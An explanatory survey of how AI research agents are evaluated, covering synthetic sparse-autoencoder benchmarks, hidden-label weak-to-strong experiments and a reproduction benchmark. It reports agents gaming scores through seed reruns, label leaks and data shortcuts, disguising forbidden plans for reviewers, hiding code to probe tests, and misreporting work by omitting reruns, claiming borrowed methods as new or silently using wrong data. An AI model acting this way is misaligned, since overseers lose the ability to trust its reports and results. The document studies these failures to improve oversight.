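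A sentence about French contract law might, for instance, produce 5 times a "French" direction plus 4 times a "legal" direction. A sparse autoencoder has to work out both directions and both strengths from activations alone, with no labels. Its encoder converts an activation a into a list f that is mostly zeros, and its decoder converts f back into an approximation â:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

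â = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are offsets, and σ sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it stands for. Training reduces the squared difference between a and â while keeping the number of active latents small.

The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of their list of latents, which pushes general concepts to the front.

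Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers can't compare an autoencoder's directions with the right ones. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are right, because different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same activation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as whether one latent can predict the sentiment of a text. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, collects the most widely used of these tests.

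### How SynthSAEBench makes activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It works as follows:

1. **Directions.** The program draws 16,384 random directions and pushes them apart for 100 rounds. Each still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, on average. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
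2. **Frequencies.** Each feature gets a probability of firing, which falls from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest along a curve like that of word frequencies.
3. **Correlation.** For every activation, the program draws a normally distributed random number for each feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its probability (about 0.25 for a probability of 0.4). Because 25 shared factors influence the draws, some features tend to fire together.
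4. **Strength.** Each firing feature gets a random strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
5. **Hierarchy.** The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each feature above the lowest level has four children. It switches off any child whose parent is off, and leaves at most one sibling on. "Golden retriever" thus requires "dog", and nothing is both a dog and a bird. A strongly active parent also makes its child stronger.
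6. **Sum.** The program multiplies each active direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset.

An activation contains 34 active features on average. One graphics processor generates about 300,000 activations a second, and training an autoencoder on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a real model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

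### Scoring directions and firings

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the autoencoder has learned the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with true features so that no latent or feature appears twice and the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The MCC is the average similarity of the pairs. Take three latents and three features with these invented similarities:

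| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Latent 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to A, but each feature can be matched to only one latent. The best pairing is therefore 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, which gives an MCC of (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40)/3 = 0.65. If each latent were matched to its closest feature, the average would be 0.70, but A would count twice.

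The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. Suppose feature A is active in 100 of 1,000 activations, and latent 1 fires 120 times, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 combines the two as

2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

To compute F1, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature, even if another latent has the same closest feature. It reports the average F1 over all latents.

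### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best autoencoders, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain the information that the autoencoders missed.

Matryoshka autoencoders were poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier choices left over, were the best at it but scored badly on both MCC and F1. When the researchers fit the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its feature scores fell, apparently because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. This would have looked like an improvement on a real model, where researchers can see only the reconstruction.

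In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in a simpler test. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct number to activate, so a perfect solution was available. With realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

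The features they found were almost all common ones. By the study's formula for frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every feature fired equally often, BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet it and the other two weak designs explained around 67% of the variance, because with so many directions in so few dimensions, wrong directions can add up to nearly the right activation. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this version, which the researchers attribute to its stricter limit on active latents.

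Rankings also depend on the set-up, even on the same artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and found that Matryoshka recovered features worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that it recovered them better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Developers choosing a design should therefore be wary of a ranking from a single set-up.

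### Partly random autoencoders on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. Real activations have no known features to compare against, so the team tested how well an autoencoder could score without learning properly. They trained three restricted versions of each design. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

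| Test | What it measures | Best partly random version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | How well swapping latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

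In the editing test, a good swap makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the best handicapped version changes from test to test. With BatchTopK, the version with a fixed random decoder scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen version scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Across two models and several layers, full training was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though many of the gaps were small.

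The soft-frozen version isn't very random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature. But a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can tilt far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6, and the encoder is free to learn, so such an autoencoder may have learned a good deal about the model.

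Benchmark scores do fall when an autoencoder is completely randomised. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) randomised both the encoder and the decoder of a public Gemma autoencoder, keeping only the number of active latents the same. Its interpretability score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, its accuracy at probing with five latents from 0.86 to 0.74, and its editing score from 0.70 to 0.29. When Chanin instead shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, the interpretability and probing scores hardly changed. Both scores depend only on when latents fire, so a high score on either is no evidence that the directions are right.

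### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Chanin also used SynthSAEBench to check the indirect tests against known answers. The study covered 35 trained autoencoders of five designs, plus three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one whose latents were exactly the first 4,096 true features. Chanin built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether autoencoders with a higher MCC also scored higher on them. The figures below are rank correlations across the 35 trained autoencoders, where +1 means the test ranks them in the same order as MCC and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

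**Sparse probing** correlated fairly well with true quality, from +0.49 to +0.87 at the standard setting, depending on the task. But it barely separates good autoencoders from mediocre ones. On tasks about single features, almost all 35 autoencoders scored over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

**Targeted Probe Perturbation** switches off the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether similar categories can still be recognised. At the standard setting of ten latents, its correlation with MCC was −0.03, so its scores did not indicate quality.

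**Spurious Correlation Removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The correlation between score and autoencoder quality was +0.65 with ten latents switched off but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with ten, the perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones.

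Chanin recommends abandoning the last two. Results from a real model, Gemma 2 2B, support this, since both tests gave lower scores as training went on when they switched off 50 or more latents. Researchers can't use artificial data to check automated interpretability or causal editing, because the artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model whose answers could change.

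Noise makes small differences hard to interpret even on the better tests. On one public autoencoder, two single runs of one-latent probing had to differ by 0.035 for Chanin to call the difference reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' scores of 0.69 and 0.72 differ by less than that, though they averaged three runs. Chanin had first reproduced the published scores of another public autoencoder, matching eight of the nine to within 0.012, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the bad results.

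### If the theory of features is wrong

SynthSAEBench builds every activation as a sum of directions, which is what sparse autoencoders assume. Real models may store some concepts differently, for example along curved surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this, and argue that this simplification makes their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". They say a design that fails even when its central assumption is true by construction is very unlikely to work on a language model.

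The argument from artificial data is strongest against general claims, because a single counterexample can refute them. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders explained most of the variance but recovered almost none of the right features, so good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features. This holds whatever real models are like. Similarly, a test that ranks a perfect autoencoder below flawed ones can't be a reliable measure of quality.

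The argument is weaker as a prediction about real models, because artificial data can be harder than real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how many features a language model has, or how correlated, hierarchical and overlapping those features are. Some of these unknowns matter little. They chose an overlap like that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but by their approximation overlap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so it would be less than a fifth smaller if the true number were a million. Feature frequencies matter much more, as TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% shows.

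The artificial data reproduces several patterns known from real models. For example, Matryoshka sparse autoencoders learn good features despite poor reconstruction. This supports using the artificial data, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because the designers already knew the patterns and deliberately included known difficulties.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include, and want the benchmark to complement tests on real models rather than replace them. Korznikov and colleagues left correlations out of their artificial data and describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. Chanin's validity study used only one kind of artificial model. The correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal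 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 depending on that model's settings, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

### When an agent optimises against the planted answer

A success on artificial data may depend on a peculiarity of that data, and an AI agent can search for such peculiarities quickly. Chanin's post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes telling Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the SynthSAEBench scores and leaving it to run overnight. Claude proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported on them. By morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, as high as the classifiers trained with the true answers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, leaving little room for improvement, since Chanin got 0.87 from a decoder of the same width trained on the true firings.

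The known features made each result easy to score, but they didn't protect against every mistake. In one experiment, a bug kept the new idea from running at all, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

The gains have not clearly carried over to real models. In Claude's most original change, adapted from a 2010 paper, the encoder compares its first reconstruction with the activation and corrects the latents once. At the strength that worked best on SynthSAEBench, the correction seemed to break autoencoders trained on language models, and at lower strengths Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its improvements too closely to one artificial model, and plans to use a varied set of artificial models next.

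In a comment on the SAEBench announcement, Karvonen put the cost of training six small autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B at about $1. But Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one design change on real models can easily cost over $1,000 because the tests are so noisy. Artificial data is therefore most useful for discarding weak ideas before paying for that evaluation.

At least one method that did well on artificial data has also done well on a real language model, where testing takes more compute. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced BeFOND in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. BeFOND has no separate encoder and adjusts its latents over repeated steps, so that features that could explain the same evidence compete. It beat every design they compared it with on SynthSAEBench. They then trained it on Gemma 2 2B, where its largest version scored 0.827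 on causal editing, against 0.748 for BatchTopK, and 0.789 on single-latent probing, against 0.774 for Matryoshka.

Claude's encoder and BeFOND both refine a first guess, and both did very well on the artificial data. No one could have predicted from their SynthSAEBench scores alone which of them would work on Gemma. Even BeFOND's lead in editing may not come from the directions it learned, since a partly random autoencoder had matched a trained one on that kind of test. Training BeFOND with its directions held near their random starting points would show how much of the lead depends on learning them.

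## Answers withheld from AI researchers: the weak-to-strong experiment

When Chanin told Claude to improve sparse autoencoders overnight, a program could grade every attempt because the designers of the artificial data had chosen the right features. Many real datasets also contain right answers, such as people's judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. If researchers hide those answers from AI agents, they can grade the agents' research in the same way. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) did this with agents working on an open problem in alignment.

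### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem now by using a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the AI system. The small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong. The researchers then train the larger model, the strong student, on those labels. A student that only imitates its teacher will copy the mistakes too, so researchers working on weak-to-strong supervision look for training methods that let the student use what it already knows and outperform the teacher.

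Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a method does this. Let w be the weak teacher's accuracy on a test set, s the accuracy of the student trained with the method, and t the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from true labels. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (t − w)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right, a student trained on true labels gets 80%, and a student trained with the new method gets 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it is as good as a student trained on true labels, which can still be far from perfect. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example, and would change it by more if the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels were narrower.

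Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many weights, as the student. With models this small, each training run took less than two hours. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers set aside two other tasks for later: judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and judging whether solutions to programming problems were correct. All the test sets included some questions that differed from the training data in source or difficulty.

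### Grading without reading

The researchers removed the true labels for both training and test examples from the isolated computers where the agents worked. To test an idea, an agent trained the student, collected its predictions for the test examples and sent them to a remote server. The server compared the predictions with the labels and returned only the PGR.

Hiding the labels keeps the problem intact, because an agent that had them could train the student on them directly and score about 1 without any new method. It also lets the server rank hundreds of ideas without anyone reading the code or write-ups, so people need to examine only the few at the top. In the earlier cost formula, this makes c, the cost of each check, very small and lowers r, the share of results that go to a person.

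Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. Each had a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

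Many of the methods are easy to follow. One, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines this with the untrained student's guess to get a corrected label. It then trains the student and updates the labels in two rounds.

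The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents. The researchers spent a week tuning known methods, whereas the agents worked for far more hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also request unlimited scores, which let them pick methods that happened to suit the test examples. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method. The winning score on such data is too high on average.

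### Maths, code and a production model

To test how much of the gain carried over to other tasks, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to the maths and programming tasks. They adjusted settings such as the learning rate but did not add or remove any part of a method. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the code score of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

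The maths score makes it unlikely that the best method did well on the chat test mainly by luck. The code scores show how much a method can depend on something specific to the original task, in this case a student that already guesses well.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training systems that Anthropic uses for its products. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with a PGR of 0.78. The production trial therefore did not test the method that scored 0.97. It is also weak evidence against the label-correcting method, because the researchers obtained the model's own preferences in only one simple way, by forcing it to answer A or B, and the resulting signal was too weak to correct many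 labels.

### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tasks hard to game. For the programming task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that nobody could predict the label from the difficulty alone. The agents still found several ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- **Patterns in the data.** In the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose it. In the programming task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models tended to be right.
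- **Solving the task another way.** Agents wrote tests for the programming solutions and ran them, which gave the labels without help from teacher or student.
- **Lucky runs.** Agents trained the same method repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- **Leaks through the score.** By comparing the scores of almost identical submissions, agents inferred the true labels of a few test examples about which they were unsure.

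Keeping the labels on another computer does not prevent any of this. An agent that runs the programs predicts the labels correctly, so its high score from the server is accurate. But the score does not show that the agent has found a better way for a strong model to learn from a weak one.

If reruns of one method give PGRs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Luck alone would then make the method look about 0.075 better than it is.

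Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough for practical research, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. This makes sense because an agent that has found a pattern in the data benefits from it on its first submission.

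Test questions chosen from other sources to differ from the training set did not expose the hacks in maths and code either, because methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on them too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents work on several datasets during the search, and that researchers then test the resulting methods on entirely new ones. The new datasets probably also need to involve a different kind of task. Choosing the most common answer may work on new maths problems too, but it has no equivalent when the task is to predict which chatbot answer people prefer.

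Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and says people should inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Agents may also attack a hidden test more directly. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating on its software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions to learn about the tests.

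Even so, Wen and colleagues say that they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would need to propose them. If proposing an idea took ten times as long as verifying it, the formula (m + v)/v would give a speedup of up to eleven times. But their comparison is an impression. They report no hours, and they did not do the work of proposing these solutions themselves. The comparison also concerns ideas that people can still understand. They expect methods to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

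### What the score missed in Arcadia Impact's runs

Judging a whole run is harder than judging its best idea. In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three of its own automated research projects. A typical run used four to six Claude agents, lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could see each other's work and a leaderboard of scores from a hidden evaluation.

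To learn what the scores didn't measure, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working on. A second model rated the answers and the agent's behaviour from 0, for pursuing only the measured result, to 100, for pursuing what the researcher wanted. An agent can lie in its answers, so the team used low ratings mainly to choose which parts of the logs to read.

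One project was to teach a model made-up combinations of attributes, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing attribute. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. But the team found through the check-ins that one agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor, and another had skipped the public test and tuned its method directly on the hidden score. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky one. None of this ruined the run, but the researcher had missed it. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run tend to ask their AI tools to look for what they expect.

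In the project on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, the agents had to install a backdoor that would survive further training. The score failed in a different way here, because the agents reached the top of the scale almost at once. Since they could not raise the score any further, they built harder tests of their own and found a method that withstood random fine-tuning. The team considers this by far the most successful of its three projects, although the official score could not reflect any of the later progress. The work was also hard to check, because the agents' descriptions became so full of private shorthand that people struggled to tell what the agents had done.

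The last project had no clear right answer. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and a language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the grader's scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text until it got a high score. When the researchers asked for proper research, the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score.

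The team repeated both projects. The rerun of the backdoor project used one fewer agent. The agents again concluded that the official test was too easy, built stronger ones and tried similar strategies. For the blog post, the team switched from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, extended the run from 6 hours to 16 and did not intervene. The new agents also resubmitted drafts, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Without anyone suggesting it, they chose the same main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a widely used evaluation program.

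The repeats show that the behaviour was not a fluke. They also show that agreement between two runs can be weak evidence that a result is good, since agents that take the same shortcut will agree either way. Even changing the model did not prevent this common-mode failure here.

The human reading of the repeated blog-post run was also wrong, this time because it was too harsh. The researcher had dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed stretches of real work. One agent, restarted with an empty memory, stopped chasing scores and began collecting and analysing posts from an online alignment forum. It went back to chasing scores as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

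Three projects chosen by the team that ran them can't establish how common these problems are, but they show that a rising score and a researcher's overall impression are both unreliable summaries of a couple of hundred submissions.

### A benchmark the agents never see

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a broader set of problems and added several defences against gaming. The problems were ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. They had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

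The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

This fraction has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score in place of the student trained on true labels. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions, which penalises uneven results. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

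The agents never saw the test questions and submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not use the score to infer individual labels. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper and could not change it after learning the result. Other models read the code, looked for forbidden data and rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description. Shen and colleagues found similar mismatches in automated research. One further benchmark for each failure stayed completely hidden and was not mentioned in the agents' instructions.

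Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). The top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had made no difference on that benchmark, the chance of all ten improving would have been about 1 in 1,000. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which supports the April study's advice to use several.

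Beating an untrained model is a modest requirement, though, and some hidden benchmarks were closer to the visible ones than others. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the visible test used simple text tasks, while the hidden test used an agent with tools.

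The researchers themselves used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to study further. They picked the one with the best score, so that score was no longer an unbiased estimate for the chosen method. They therefore used Petri, the auditing program that also appeared in AuditBench, as the final test. In Petri's conversations, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure.

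A separate check was meant to catch methods that damaged a model's general abilities. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. A pass therefore did not reveal that all ten chosen methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

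For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, each spending up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison.

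After the runs, a monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one agent reasoned. In other cases, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method. The 2.4% is a minimum because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Its final judgements also came from the same model that powered the agents.

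As in April, the team also tried a production-grade model, this time with more success. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent had used the same kind of audit to improve its data, so this result was not independently tested, unlike those for the small models.

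### Human discoveries as the hidden answer

All these experiments begin with a measure that someone trusts. A test of how well agents do research can instead use a hidden answer that people have discovered but the agents have not yet seen.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The hidden answer was a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In such training, a model usually learns from a single score for each attempt. The new method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into more detailed guidance without a separate teacher.

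Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and cut them off from the internet. It then compared their gains over a strong existing method with the gain from the human discovery. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, but its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. At equal training times and without the reruns, Sol achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

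The agents' reports did not make this clear. Both models knew that the reruns would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented methods as new, although the models' reasoning showed that the methods came from earlier work. The people running the test had the answer and knew what a good result would look like, but this saved them little of the work of deciding what the agents had achieved, because they had to check every result themselves.

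A hidden human discovery also stops being a test of discovery once new models know about it. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, which it didn't mention in its report. It had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Even these models, and Fable 5 when given the paper's text, fell short of the published result. For them, the test was still useful as a measure of how well they could reproduce known work.

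Agents did better in a contest that the AI company Prime Intellect scored similarly. The task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and matching the human record of 2,600 earned full marks. Fable 5 and Opus 5 performed far better than the other models, without internet access. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the winning techniques resembled published ones. A fixed score can therefore rank improvements without showing whether an agent can produce the kind of new idea Epoch AI was looking for.

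The persona experiment used a design that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, with no numerical score to compare. The oracle is the judgement that the unpublished paper's researchers formed over months of work on the same question, so the agent's findings don't have to match the paper's. Ordinary peer review would be a poor substitute for that judgement. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions.

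In their other case, the agent studied how to detect changes in a model's input data. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector based on the model's internal activity would work. The reviewer gave the paper 1 out of 6 and called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt must fail. A scoring server can't detect this kind of error, because every number in such a paper can be correct even when the conclusion is unjustified.

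The agents' own AI reviewers pointed out that six failed measures did not rule out a seventh. But the agents treated serious objections much like minor ones and mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. To check whether the model or its agent program was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated this case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the same weaknesses appeared, and it used up its $3,000 of model credits in just over two days, before properly testing its best candidate.

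This kind of grading is expensive. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, in addition to the expert reviews, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, a hundred hours would cost $15,000. The two main agents together cost a little over $2,000 in model credits, plus processor rental. The team spent much of its analysis time explaining why the agents had failed, so a simple verdict would have taken less time, but it would still have required a reviewer who knew the question well.

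## Reproducing published results first: the RECLAIM benchmark

A test with a withheld answer requires someone who knows the answer and can keep it from the agents. Published results are much easier to find, and an agent can try to reproduce one with its own set-up before it attempts anything new.

Suppose a published training method reaches 80% accuracy, and an agent reports that its modification raises accuracy from 71% to 76%. The agent's version of the original method is nine points below the published result, so the modification may only have made up for a mistake in the agent's own set-up.

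*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. The logs of the 400 attempts also show which faults a comparison with a known result catches and which it misses.

### What a match rules out

A match is evidence about everything that the known experiment and the new one have in common. It makes these faults less likely:

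- **Wrong data or settings.** One RECLAIM agent had to test a route-planning method with an optional feature switched off. The authors' script read the word "False" as true, so the feature stayed on. The agent's routes were 2.86% longer than the best ones instead of 3.25%, and 2.86% was the paper's figure for the method with the feature on.
- **Wrong metric.** An agent that averages accuracy over classes when the paper averages over examples will usually miss the published figure.
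- **Broken training.** A learning rate ten times too high, or a layer that never gets updated, generally costs enough accuracy to notice.

A match tells us nothing about code that the agent adds afterwards. The persona agent described earlier could have reproduced a published fine-tuning result perfectly and still have measured traits with a circular word count. A match also doesn't expose an error that the agent shares with the original paper. If the paper's code lets test examples leak into the training data, an agent that runs this code will reproduce both the leak and the published number.

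The agent has usually read the number it is supposed to reproduce. In nine RECLAIM runs, the agent computed a value that missed the target, found a closer one in a file the authors had supplied, and reported that instead.

In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reproduce a paper's baseline and then improve on it, in eleven projects from different fields. Reproducing the baselines exposed problems, such as a repository whose output differed from the figures in the paper. But Claude also used the wrong data files in one case and synthetic data in another. Both times it got plausible results and gave no warning, so Suwannik had to notice the problem.

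One network security paper relied on a proprietary simulator, so Claude wrote a simplified substitute and calibrated it to approximate the original. This weakens the check, because a substitute adjusted to fit the known results will tend to match them whether or not it is right. Claude reported improvements in all eleven projects, but Suwannik did not check the code independently, so nobody knows how many are real.

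### One number per paper

The papers in RECLAIM come from NeurIPS 2025. A language model read 1,000 of the conference's papers, picked out each one's central claim and looked for the code, data and trained models that its authors had released. People then audited a pool of 200, and the final 100 came from that pool.

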